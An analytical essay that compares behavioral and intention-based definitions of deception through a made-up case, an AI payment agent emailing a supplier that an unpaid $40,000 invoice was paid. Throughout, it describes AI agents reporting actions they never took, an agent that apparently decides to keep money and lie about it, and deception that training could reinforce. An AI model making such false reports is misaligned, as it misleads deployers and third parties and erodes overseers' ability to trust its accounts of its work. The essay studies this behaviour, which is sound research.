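# Behavioral and intention-based definitions of deception applied to false reports by AI agents

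## A false "payment sent" message in five versions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a payment interface or an email account, and then reports what it did. Sometimes the agent reports completing an action that never took place. Whether this false report counts as deception depends on the definition. Behavioral definitions are based on what a system does and causes, and do not require belief or intent. Intention-based definitions require the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

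In this fictitious example, a company, the buyer, lets an agent handle its bills. The agent emails a supplier that the buyer paid the supplier's $40,000 invoice today, but no money moved. The supplier relies on the email and ships a new $25,000 order to the buyer. It also makes payments that it expects the $40,000 to cover, and its bank charges it $900 in overdraft interest. It bears a $10,000 fee on a loan that it arranged because it expected the cash, an unusual loss that the buyer may have had no reason to foresee. The buyer would still owe the $40,000 if the agent had written nothing, but the other three sums arose because the supplier believed the email.

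The buyer in this example is the deployer, and the agent writes in the buyer's name. The supplier is the recipient, an outside party that had no part in deploying the agent.

### How an agent acts and reports

A language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives a request, along with the deployer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), descriptions of the available tools and the earlier conversation. It responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool, and that response becomes the final report.

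In a clean run, the buyer's agent would look up the invoice, request a $40,000 transfer through the payment tool, receive a confirmation, request an email to the supplier through the email tool, and close with a short message to the buyer. The model writes the email, and nothing in the basic cycle compares its contents with the bank's records. Anthropic's software labels a run "success" if the model finished normally, whether or not the payment went through. To check the payment, a deployer can add a "hook", which the guide lists as a piece of the deployer's own code that runs when the agent finishes and can validate the result.

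The model's context is all the text it can draw on during a session: instructions, tool requests, tool results and its own earlier output. The documentation of Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, describes this accumulated history as the model's working memory for the task. The history can also include the reasoning that some models write out before they respond.

A falsehood can enter at any of these points, starting with the instructions. A person can write the false statement into them. Perhaps more often, the instructions don't cover a situation the model encounters. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) audited the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software packages for building agents, and found that none included guidance on what the model should do when a tool fails.

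The next weak point is the tool request, which the model may omit or leave incomplete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the employee handbook. The email mentioned an attached handbook, but the tool call contained no attachment. As in the payment example, though with lower stakes, the false statement was in a message to someone else, and the agent performed one action, sending the message, while misdescribing another, attaching the handbook.

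Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 test items in which a model had to call a tool to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. Their main analysis covered 688 of these items and one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model either asserted a value that the tool's reply could not support or invented a reason for declining, so the label implies nothing about intent. When the reply carried an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer under a prompt of the kind that deployers use. When the reply carried the status "ok" but the value was missing, garbled or blacked out, dishonest answers became common, reaching 45.3% for blacked-out values. The tools were simulated and the items involved lookups rather than payments, so these percentages do not carry over to payment agents. Still, the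 results suggest that the risk is greatest when the model has to infer a failure without an error status.

The model may also lose sight of an error that the payment tool returned earlier. When a session grows too long, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out details such as that error. Information can also be lost when a main agent hands part of a job to a second agent, because only the second agent's final response comes back, as a tool result. If that response is false, the main agent receives it in the same form as a genuine confirmation.

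Recorded reasoning does not always protect against false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the actual state of the system does not match, as when an airline agent confirms a refund that the database does not contain. The model with the highest rate of false success on one benchmark tended to reason that the action should have worked, rather than check whether it had.

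An agent's final report can omit or overstate things even when every earlier step is on record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of test runs. For every model, in most of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the unread files.

### The five cases

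The supplier's email could have come about in many ways. Five are enough to separate the definitions.

In the *failed call*, the agent requests the transfer and the payment tool returns a readable error, such as insufficient funds. The agent still writes "payment sent" in its email, which contradicts the error in its context.

In the *no call* case, the agent never uses the payment tool. It may have opened the invoice, found the supplier's address and then written the email. It has therefore received neither an error that contradicts the message nor a confirmation that supports it.

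The *withheld payment* differs from this in its recorded reasoning, which contains a decision to keep the money and tell the supplier it has been sent. Such a case is plausible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a model in a simulated vending business fabricated supplier bids while building up a record balance.

In the *wrong confirmation*, the agent correctly requests the transfer, the bank's system wrongly reports success, and the agent reports that the payment was sent. This case is harder than the misleading "ok" replies that Sethi and colleagues tested, because nothing in the agent's context points to a failure. In those replies, a blacked-out or garbled value gave a careful reader some reason for doubt.

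The last version is the *instructed statement*. A manager at the buyer knows that nobody has paid the invoice but tells the agent to write that the payment went out. The agent may have no information about the payment beyond what the manager typed.

The email is the same in all five cases, including the amount and the date. The supplier holds the same false belief for the same reason, ships the same goods and pays the same interest and fee. The cases differ only on the buyer's side, mostly in the session log. Such logs can be quite complete. For example, sessions in Mistral's *Managed Agents*, a service for running agents, keep every message, tool call and result.

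A complete log makes some of the distinctions easy. The failed call leaves an error message, while the no call case leaves no payment request. Other distinctions are harder to make. A withheld payment looks exactly like a no call unless the model's reasoning was recorded, and some models don't produce reasoning and some deployers don't keep it. The log of a wrong confirmation matches the log of a real payment, so only the bank's records can reveal the mistake. For an instructed statement, the log shows what the manager typed but not necessarily what the manager knew. In a borderline version of the failed call, the error appeared, but a summary had removed it from the context by the time the agent wrote the email. An investigator would then need to know what text was in the model's context when it wrote the email, as well as what the tool had returned.

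### Five words for what went wrong

In everyday speech, people use several words almost interchangeably for the supplier's experience, but the words apply under different conditions.

*Falsehood* is a property of the statement alone. "Payment sent" is false in all five cases because no payment took place, whatever anyone believed.

Whether a statement is a *lie* depends on what the speaker believes. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by stating to someone else something he or she believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it turns out to be true or nobody believes it. The entry's example of a lie that turns out to be true comes from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that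 his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

*Deception*, by contrast, requires the victim to end up with a false belief. If the supplier had distrusted the email and checked its bank account, it would not have been deceived about the payment, though someone might still have lied to it. Philosophers disagree about whether deception also requires intent. A dictionary definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "to cause to believe what is false", which includes accidental cases. Many philosophers reject it for that reason. They reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. Much of the dispute about AI agents repeats this disagreement, but it is also unclear what would count as an agent's belief or intention.

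*Confabulation* is a term for how a false statement comes about. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, applies it to false content that a generative model presents with confidence. It traces such content to the way these models work, since they predict likely next words and a likely sentence can be false. This broad usage also covers output that contradicts the model's own input. A narrower sense, which separates confabulation from lying, covers only plausible false statements that the model generates to fill a gap, when nothing in the system represents them as false.

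*Misrepresentation* is chiefly a legal word for a false statement of fact that one party makes to another. Some legal claims based on misrepresentation require scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Researchers also use the word without any legal meaning. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted users' complaints on Reddit and used "execution misrepresentation" for cases where agents report actions they never took. The category made up 10.3% of the 6,623 failures they identified. It includes these false reports regardless of cause, so classifying a complaint this way does not establish what the agent's context contained or whether anyone is liable.

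More than one of these terms can apply to the same email. A statement may be false and misleading without being a lie, and a confabulated sentence may be a misrepresentation in the legal sense once someone relies on it.

Three questions remain about the supplier's email. Which of the five cases are deception under a behavioral definition, and which under an intention-based one? What changes once the message reaches a supplier who did not choose the agent and cannot see its log? Should the label affect whether the supplier can recover the price of the $25,000 order, the $900 in interest and the $10,000 fee?

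## Definitions that look only at behavior and its effects

Behavioral definitions are attractive for judging AI agents because an investigator can apply them without first deciding whether a language model has beliefs, for example by comparing an agent's messages with a bank's records. These definitions differ in which messages qualify as deceptive. On the broadest definition, anyone who causes a false belief deceives. Narrower ones also require a pattern of false beliefs or some gain from them.

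### Three definitions

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed the broadest definition in 1977. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a person deceives by causing or allowing another person to acquire a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief, or miss out on acquiring one. This gives eight ways to deceive, four by action and four by omission. The definition has no condition on the deceiver's beliefs or intentions. It also doesn't require that the deception happen more than once or that anyone gain from it.

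The payment example meets this causal definition because the buyer reads "payment sent" and forms a false belief. Some true statements also meet it when the reader misunderstands them. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis, so she has deceived him in the causal sense. An agent that truthfully writes "payment submitted" to a buyer who takes this to mean "payment received" would deceive the buyer in the same way.

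Critics of the definition object that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has not made the same mistake as someone who thinks it is Riga. The "allowing" half is even broader. Without a condition on intent, it could include an engineer at the buyer who saw the failed transfer on a screen and assumed that a colleague was dealing with it. The phrase "another person" also implies that the deceiver is a person, so applying the definition to an AI agent means dropping that restriction.

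*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition written for AI systems, under which a system behaves deceptively when it "systematically causes others to form false beliefs" and does this "as a way of promoting an outcome different than seeking the truth". An isolated false belief isn't enough, and neither is a regular one that promotes no other outcome. The system does not need to have the goal of producing false beliefs, or any goals in the literal sense, although Park and colleagues think some systems may have them. The false beliefs only need a systematic connection to some outcome in the system's "training or functioning", such as winning games, pleasing users or imitating text.

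Their leading example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. The outcome it pursued was winning the game. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be honest, so on this definition a system can be deceptive even if its developer meant it to be honest. Another of their examples is language models that imitate human writing and so repeat human misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis.

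A more formal definition comes from Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey of the field. At time *t*, a signaler sends a signal *Y* to a receiver, who forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The action *A* gives the signaler an actual or potential gain in utility, meaning that the signaler does better by some measure. The gain can be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
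- The action is a rational response to the belief *X*, under some model of how the receiver makes decisions with limited information and ability.
- The belief *X* differs from what the signaler believes. It does not have to be false.

Deception can build up over many messages. The survey defines "sustained deception" as a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that increases, or could increase, the signaler's utility.

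The condition on belief requires an investigator to decide what the agent believes, which behavioral definitions were meant to avoid. The definition also counts the prisoner in Sartre's story as deceiving his guards, even though the lie they believed turned out to be true. His case meets every condition because the guards act sensibly on what he tells them, he gains when they release him, and their belief differs from his.

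Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe the test as whether signals systematically produce false beliefs, change the receiver's behavior and benefit the sender. Comparing the receiver's belief with the facts would fit that description better, but it would remove one of the definition's protections for honest mistakes, since a mistaken sender shares the receiver's false belief.

### From fireflies to language models

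The survey takes its approach from the study of animal signals, where researchers needed an account of deception for creatures that probably have no intentions. In a standard example, also used in *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017), female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that fly down to mate.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this idea a mathematical form. He measures the information that a message *m* carries about a possible state of the world *q* as

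I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

Here P(q) is the probability of the state before the message and P(q | m) is its probability afterward. The result is positive if the message makes the state more likely and negative if the message makes it less likely. A message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual, and the firefly's flash does both.

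Any signal that is usually right misinforms people when it is wrong, so a definition of deception needs more than misinformation. According to Artiga and Paternotte, Skyrms therefore adds that signals of this type must systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Benefit and harm are relative to what each would have got if the receiver had responded in the best way to the actual situation. The biologists Searcy and Nowicki require the benefit to the sender but not the harm to the receiver.

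Artiga and Paternotte reject both requirements. People sometimes tell white lies that leave them worse off and help the listener, and these still seem deceptive. They admit that they found no real animal equivalent and had to invent examples. Artiga and Paternotte instead define deception by function. A state is deceptive if it leads to misinformation and has the function of either causing misinformation or stopping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information.

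"Function" here means the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection favored them because they pump blood. When a capuchin monkey wrongly thinks it has seen a predator, its alarm call misinforms the group. The call is an error rather than deception, since alarm calls exist because they often gave real warnings. For humans, a function can come from an intention, so a single statement made to mislead can be deceptive without being part of a pattern.

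This view has gained support among philosophers. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Vladimir Krstić says he had planned to argue that deception is a kind of manipulation, until arguments by Don Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte changed his mind. *Deception as Mimicry* answers later objections to the functional theory and argues that models of senders and receivers tend to lead to the wrong kind of definition. If that is right, the survey's definition would share the problem, because it has the same structure.

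For an AI agent, training could play the role of natural selection. Suppose human raters scored an agent's reports during training but could not see the bank's records. They might give higher scores to reports of finished work, and training would then strengthen the habit of writing "payment sent" because the raters believed it. The habit would exist partly because it misled people. Now suppose a faulty software update makes another agent write "payment sent" whenever its tool times out. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse a signal. They consider this closer to a collective error, since the misuse did not spread because of its effects. The two agents could leave identical logs, but only the first would be deceptive on the functional account.

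*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a scale from animal research that begins with passive deception, such as camouflage. Next is conditioned deception, such as an opossum instinctively playing dead when it feels threatened. The most complex kind is tactical deception, which researchers have documented in some primates and crows, and the paper focuses only on detecting this kind. Behavioral definitions can include all of these. The habit of the agent that learned to please its raters is still far from plotting and would probably count as conditioned deception.

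### What "systematic" requires

Park and colleagues contrast systematic false beliefs with coincidental ones. The contrast suggests a stable tendency toward one kind of error, which is different from a high error rate. An invented example shows why. The buyer's agent handles 1,000 payment tasks, with these results:

| | Agent reports "sent" | Agent reports "failed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment made | 897 | 3 | 900 |
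| Payment not made | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The agent is wrong in 48 cases, an overall error rate of 4.8%, but it misreports 45% of the failures and only 0.3% of the successes. If it misreported failures and successes at the same rate, the 48 errors would consist of about 5 failures reported as sent and about 43 successes reported as failed. The actual counts are 45 and 3. If the tasks are independent, this result would almost never occur by chance.

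The comparison has to use rates because failures are much rarer than successes. If the 48 errors had been split evenly between the two directions, the agent would still have misreported 24% of failures and less than 3% of successes.

Skyrms's measure does not detect the lean, which appears only when someone compares how often each kind of error occurs. The buyer should put the chance that a payment failed at 10% before reading a report, and at 45 in 942, or about 4.8%, after reading "sent". Each of the 45 false reports of success therefore carries log₂(0.048/0.10), or about −1.1 bits, of information about the true state. An even-handed agent with 5 false reports of success and 43 false reports of failure would say "sent" 862 times and be wrong in 5 of them. Those 5 reports would each carry about −4.1 bits, because the buyer has more reason to trust "sent" from this agent. By this measure,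 the agent whose "sent" reports are more reliable misinforms the buyer more when one of them is false.

This is also why a single false "payment sent" can't settle the question. Either agent could have sent it, but it is still evidence, because the leaning agent is nine times as likely to misreport a failed payment (45% against 5%). If an investigator first thought the two agents were equally likely to be responsible, the chance that it was the leaning one is now 90%. If only 1 agent in 100 leans this way, the chance is about 8%, and the investigator can't work out from the message which starting point is right.

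Even the full record can support different answers, depending on which cases the investigator groups together. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 failures the payment tool returned a readable error, and the agent misreported 1 of them (2%). In the other 50, the tool returned "ok" without a confirmation number, and the agent misreported 44 (88%). Sethi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their lookup tests. If the investigator grouped only the failures with a readable error, the one false report would look like an accident, although the agent misreported 45% of failures overall.

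Grouping by time could change the answer again. If 40 of the 45 false reports came from one afternoon when the payment tool was down, the agent misreported only 5 of the other 60 failures. The 40 reports might have a single cause, which would make them weak evidence of a general habit. An investigator could also make the group so small that any error looks systematic. For example, there may be only one failed $40,000 transfer to this supplier on this date, so a single false report gives that group a misreporting rate of 100%.

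A sensible way to choose the group of cases is by what the agent saw, such as a readable error or an empty reply, because the question is how the agent tends to respond in those circumstances. The investigator should also choose the group before looking at the results. Chen and colleagues partly take this approach. To separate deception from hallucination, their word for a model's unfounded output, they look for false signals that recur in similar contexts, become more likely as they become more useful to the signaler, and affect what the receiver believes and does.

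Researchers could test all of this for a payment agent in a simulation. They could repeat the same failed transfer many times, vary whether reporting success raises the agent's score, and withhold the report from some buyers to see what they do without it. The researchers would still have to judge what counts as "similar", but others could inspect that choice.

A false report also doesn't always produce a false belief. A buyer whose software checks every report against the bank's records might never believe any of the 45 false ones, and another buyer may have learned that "sent" from this agent only means "requested". Artiga and Paternotte describe a related argument by the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, who holds that a signal does not deceive if everyone in a population uses it in the same way, because receivers have learned how to respond to it. Under a definition that requires systematic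 false beliefs, whether an agent is deceptive therefore depends on its readers as well as its own behavior, so the same agent could be deceptive toward a new customer but not toward an experienced one.

### The five cases as reports to the deployer

In each of the five cases, suppose that the agent finishes by telling the buyer that the payment went out. The definitions then give these answers:

| Case | Causal definition | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
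|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | Deception | Deception if it reflects a tendency that promotes another outcome | Deception if the agent gains and the error message counts as its belief |
| No call | Deception | Probably not if it happens once | Unclear, but probably not if it happens once |
| Withheld payment | Deception | Probably deception | Deception if the agent gains and its reasoning shows its belief |
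| Wrong confirmation | Deception | Probably not | Not if the agent believed the bank |
| Instructed statement | Not toward the manager who knew | Not toward that manager | Not toward that manager |

The definitions differ most clearly on the wrong confirmation. The causal definition counts it as deception by both the agent and the bank, because both caused the buyer's false belief. Park and colleagues' definition probably excludes it because the agent was passing on the best information it had. It would probably exclude it even if the bank's system were wrong every week. The buyer would then regularly form false beliefs, but the agent would still report failures whenever the bank reported them, so the bias would come from the bank. An investigator who treated the agent and the bank's interface as one system would reach a different answer.

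How the survey's definition applies here depends on whether the buyer's belief is compared with the agent's belief or with the facts. If it is compared with the agent's belief, the condition on belief fails, because any belief the agent has presumably matches the buyer's. If it is compared with the facts, the condition is met, and the case is excluded only because it lacks a gain or a recurring pattern.

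It is harder to classify a single case in which an agent reports success without calling the payment tool. It could be a confabulation, which Park and colleagues treat as a separate source of false information. If the agent regularly skips the tool and reports success, the pattern may satisfy their definition, even though each message looks the same as the one in the single case. Defining deception by a pattern therefore has the uncomfortable result that a buyer could discover years later that the first such message was deceptive.

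If "systematically" means "often", an agent that decided once to withhold the payment and lie about it would not be deceptive. Park and colleagues probably don't mean this, because their examples include a single message in which CICERO, after ten minutes offline, told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They seem to care whether the false belief was connected to an outcome or was a coincidence. One episode can show such a connection if the agent's recorded reasoning is a reliable guide to why it wrote the message. Otherwise, only repeated trials can show it.

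In the instructed statement, the manager already knows that nobody has paid, so the agent's report cannot give the manager a false belief. If a bookkeeper at the buyer reads the report and marks the invoice as paid, the causal definition counts both the agent and the manager as deceivers. On the functional account, the manager's intention could give the message its function even if the agent had no motive of its own. The supplier's position is closer to the bookkeeper's than to the manager's.

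### Faulty gauges and the question of whose outcome

Behavioral definitions face the objection that they include things nobody would accuse of deception. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" causes false beliefs, and its errors are always in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the dictionary definition of deception, which would include a white object that looks red in a certain light. Behavioral definitions can also count honest mistakes as deception. If Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she has deceived him in the causal sense.

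Chisholm and Feehan can accept this, since they believe that people can deceive by mistake. A buyer who only wants to know how far to trust an agent's messages may not care why a message was false. But saying that the agent "deceived" the buyer would then mean only that the buyer believed something false because of the agent, which the bank's records and the buyer's reaction would already have shown. Artiga and Paternotte think any acceptable account must separate deception from error.

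The narrower definitions exclude the stuck gauge because its false readings promote nothing. If a car dealer had adjusted the gauge to read high, the readings would help sell cars, and the functional account would treat them as deceptive. This reply works, but it relies on the gauge's history, which nobody could learn by watching the needle because it would be in the same place in both cases.

A second objection is that these definitions may still rely on intentions without naming them, because "benefit" and "promoting an outcome" are words about goals. Whether the objection holds depends on whose outcome counts.

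If the benefit is the agent's, we have to explain what it means for an agent to do well. Chen and colleagues mention continued use and positive evaluations as possible benefits to a model. But it isn't obvious that a model is better off when people use it more, and true reports can earn the same benefits.

If a false report must serve the deployer's goal to count as deception, very few false reports to the deployer would qualify. A company that uses an agent to pay an invoice wants the invoice paid, and a false "payment sent" leaves it with an angry supplier and a debt it thinks it has settled. This may change when the person misled is outside the company.

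The training process is the most natural candidate, and it fits Park and colleagues' reference to a system's "training or functioning". Training can favor an outcome even if the resulting agent wants nothing, just as natural selection favors the firefly's flash without any plan. Developers could test this claim by retraining the agent with raters who check each report against the bank's records. If the agent then stopped leaning toward "sent", that would be good evidence that the old scoring had caused the lean.

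A loose reading of the outcome condition would cover almost any model, because training on human text rewards likely sentences rather than true ones. Park and colleagues include imitation among the outcomes that can make a system deceptive, but they set confabulation aside, although it can have the same origin. Only the word "systematically" separates the two, and an agent can confabulate systematically. For example, an agent that usually fills in "payment sent" where a payment is missing would be deceptive under their wording.

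A stricter reading would require that the agent makes false reports *because* people believe them. If an agent writes "payment sent" only because such sentences usually follow invoices, its false reports would be errors, since it would write them even if no reader had ever believed them. An agent that learned the phrase because misled raters approved of it would be deceptive. This reading is close to Artiga and Paternotte's account, and to the survey's distinction between a learned strategy and an accidental benefit. It doesn't count the stuck gauge as deceptive, and it doesn't require the agent to have intentions. But applying it requires training records and repeated experiments. The agent's developer may have these, but the buyer usually won't, and the log of a single payment can't replace them.

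## Definitions that require belief and intent

Most philosophers define deception by what the deceiver believes and intends. If an AI agent falsely reported "payment sent", they would ask what it believed and what it was trying to achieve, and they would treat its training only as evidence of either. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, sides with the "vast majority of thinkers" in treating intention as necessary. But philosophers wrote these definitions for people, and they disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions.

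### The traditional definition and two amendments

James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven definitions of deceiving, numbered D1 to D7. D7 is Chisholm and Feehan's causal definition, and the other six all require intent. Three of those six can give different answers about an AI agent:

- D1, the traditional definition: *x* intentionally causes *y* to have a false belief, and *x* knows or believes that it is false.
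- D2, from the philosopher Thomas Carson: *x* intentionally causes *y* to believe *p*, *p* is false, and *x* does not believe that *p* is true.
- D4, Mahon's own: *x* intentionally causes *y* to have or keep a false belief that *x* knows or correctly believes to be false, and *x* does this by bringing about the evidence on which *y* relies.

All three exclude honest mistakes. Steffi, who sincerely told Paul that there was no talk on Friday, misled him without deceiving him.

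Carson's version is meant for speakers who have no opinion. Suppose Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. D1 doesn't count this as deception because Michael never believed the bridge was unsafe, but D2 does because he didn't believe it was safe. In another example, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives, so that Evelyn will think she sees a real rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce about it. Alyce can't tell that Evelyn's belief is false, but she seems to have deceived her. An agent that reports "payment sent" before the transfer clears, so that the buyer will believe it whether or not the transfer goes through, is in much the same position. Mahon doubts that such examples refute D1.

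D2 also requires a weaker intention. Michael wants Gertrude to believe that the bridge is safe. He doesn't want her to believe something false, since for all he knows the bridge is fine. An engineer who inspected the bridge and mistakenly judged it safe would want her to believe the same thing. Under D2, the only difference between him and Michael is that the engineer believes what he says.

Mahon's evidence condition excludes some ways of causing a false belief. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by operating on his brain or by getting him to read someone else's book on the subject. He would have deceived Ben if he had written the book himself. An agent's own false report is like the book Andrew wrote. If an agent knowingly forwarded a bank's mistaken notice, the evidence would be someone else's, so this might not count as deception under D4, which seems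 too lenient. In another respect, D4 is broader than D1, because it includes causing someone to keep a false belief. If the buyer already assumed that the payment had gone out on schedule, a false report could deceive the buyer by preventing it from learning the truth.

All three definitions require the belief to actually be false. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, instead counts intentional deception as successful if the other person is wrong from the deceiver's point of view. Suppose the agent reads an error message but reports "payment sent" anyway, and the bank then retries the transfer successfully. The buyer's belief is now true, so this is not deception under D1, but it could still meet Simpson's standard.

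### The argument for requiring intent

The main argument for an intent condition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who causes a false belief by accident misleads but does not deceive.
2. Deceiving is something that one party does to another. It isn't just something that happens to the person who ends up wrong.
3. The difference between doing this to someone and merely causing it is that the deceiver aims at it.
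4. Therefore, deceiving requires an aim, and the aim is the other person's false belief.

Examples such as Steffi's and the existence of a separate word, "mislead", support the first premise. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, acknowledges that in everyday speech people also use "deception" for inadvertent cases, such as when listeners take irony or fiction literally. The case for the narrower meaning is that philosophical work needs finer distinctions, which is a reason to adopt it but not evidence that everyday speakers are wrong.

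Chisholm, Feehan and other philosophers who accept inadvertent deception reject this premise. They can argue that Steffi's innocence affects whether we should blame her but not what happened to Paul, who misses the talk either way. Ordinary English also gives them some support, since "unless I'm deceived" usually means only "unless I'm mistaken". The phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can be "deceived" in the sense of being wrong without anyone having deceived them. Simpson suggests in a footnote that this broad use may be a faded metaphor, since people who say that their senses deceived them talk as if their senses had meant to. He doesn't develop the idea, and his main text keeps both meanings. He uses "deception simpliciter" for an error that another creature's action may have helped to cause, and "intentional deception" for an error that someone meant to cause.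 If both sides accepted those labels, they would disagree little about the first premise.

The second premise is more clearly true of lying than of deceiving. Simpson argues that a liar openly presents himself as sincere to a particular person, invites that person's trust and betrays it. But suppose Alice tells Bruce that there are no police on the road, knowing that Clive can overhear and wanting him to believe it. She hasn't lied to Clive, because she never invited his trust, but if he believes her, she has deceived him. The premise therefore shows at most that deception needs a target, whom the deceiver need not address.

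The third premise is the weakest. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis object that requiring intent excludes much animal deception, such as that of fireflies and butterflies, which simply evolved to mislead. A firefly doesn't mislead its prey by accident, yet it probably isn't trying to influence anyone's beliefs. The first two premises support only the conclusion that the false belief must not be accidental, and either an intention or a function of the kind that Artiga and Paternotte describe can meet that requirement. The difference seldom matters for people, who usually intend to mislead when they do so regularly, but it matters a great deal for a system that training may have shaped to mislead.

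Cohen gives a moral reason for defining deception strictly. Deception normally carries more moral weight than manipulation, so a definition should pick out what is essential to deception, which Cohen takes to be intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood. This is a good reason only if "you deceived me" is meant as an accusation.

### Inferring belief and intention from behavior

An intention-based definition doesn't have to rely on looking inside the agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition in which belief and intention depend only on what an agent does and what it would do in other circumstances. They apply it to structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing which of these affect which. In such a game, a signaler S deceives a target T about a proposition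 φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The outcome is its reason if the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed.

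In one of Sahbane and colleagues' two games, S is an army that is strong 90% of the time. It either defends its position or retreats, and an enemy who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. A weak army would prefer to retreat, but by defending it looks strong and avoids an attack. Agents trained on this game without safeguards learned to bluff this way.

The withheld payment has the same structure if we give it the same payoffs. Suppose the agent pays the invoice in 90% of tasks and keeps the money in the account in the other 10%. It then reports "sent" or "not sent". The buyer sees only the report and either closes the invoice or investigates, and it wants to investigate only when the money hasn't gone out. The agent gets 2 points if the buyer closes the invoice and 1 point for a true report. In a task where it has kept the money, its payoffs are:

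| Agent's report | Buyer closes the invoice | Buyer investigates |
|---|---|---|
| "Sent" | 2 | 0 |
| "Not sent" | 3 | 1 |

If the agent always reports "sent", the buyer does best to close the invoice, since 90% of these reports are true. The buyer would investigate a report of "not sent". The agent therefore gets 2 points for falsely reporting "sent" and only 1 for truthfully reporting "not sent".

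All three conditions hold. The buyer closes the invoice, as it would if it had seen the payment on a bank statement, and it would have investigated if it had seen the money still in the account. By the behavioral test, it falsely believes that the agent paid. To check the agent's intention, suppose the buyer would close the invoice whatever the agent wrote. The agent would then get 3 points for the truth and 2 for the falsehood, so it would switch to the truth. It was therefore writing "sent" to get the invoice closed. The agent also doesn't believe the payment was made, because it writes "sent" whether or not it has paid.

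The third result is odd because the same test implies that the agent doesn't believe it kept the money either. The agent's only action in the game is its report, which is the same in both situations. Yet its recorded reasoning contains a decision to keep the money. A larger model that included later actions, such as spending the $40,000 on something else, could show that the agent believes it kept the money. In the current model, the withheld payment satisfies the game's definition the way Michael satisfies D2, although in ordinary terms the agent knows that it hasn't paid.

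The game's definition also differs from D1 in that S only needs to intend T's decision. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines by the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door without having any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, a conditioned habit becomes the more likely explanation. D1 would require the dog to want its owner to believe something. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a deceiver can intend a false belief only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. The same survey cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. Current agents are much more capable than GPT-4, so they probably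 have this ability too. It is harder to determine whether an agent used it in a particular report.

The causal-game definition of intent brings intention-based definitions of deception much closer to behavioral ones. On the stricter reading of Park and colleagues' behavioral definition, an agent deceives when it makes false reports because people believe them. The causal-game test for intent is almost the same condition. Researchers could check both by changing what a false report achieves and seeing whether the agent still makes it.

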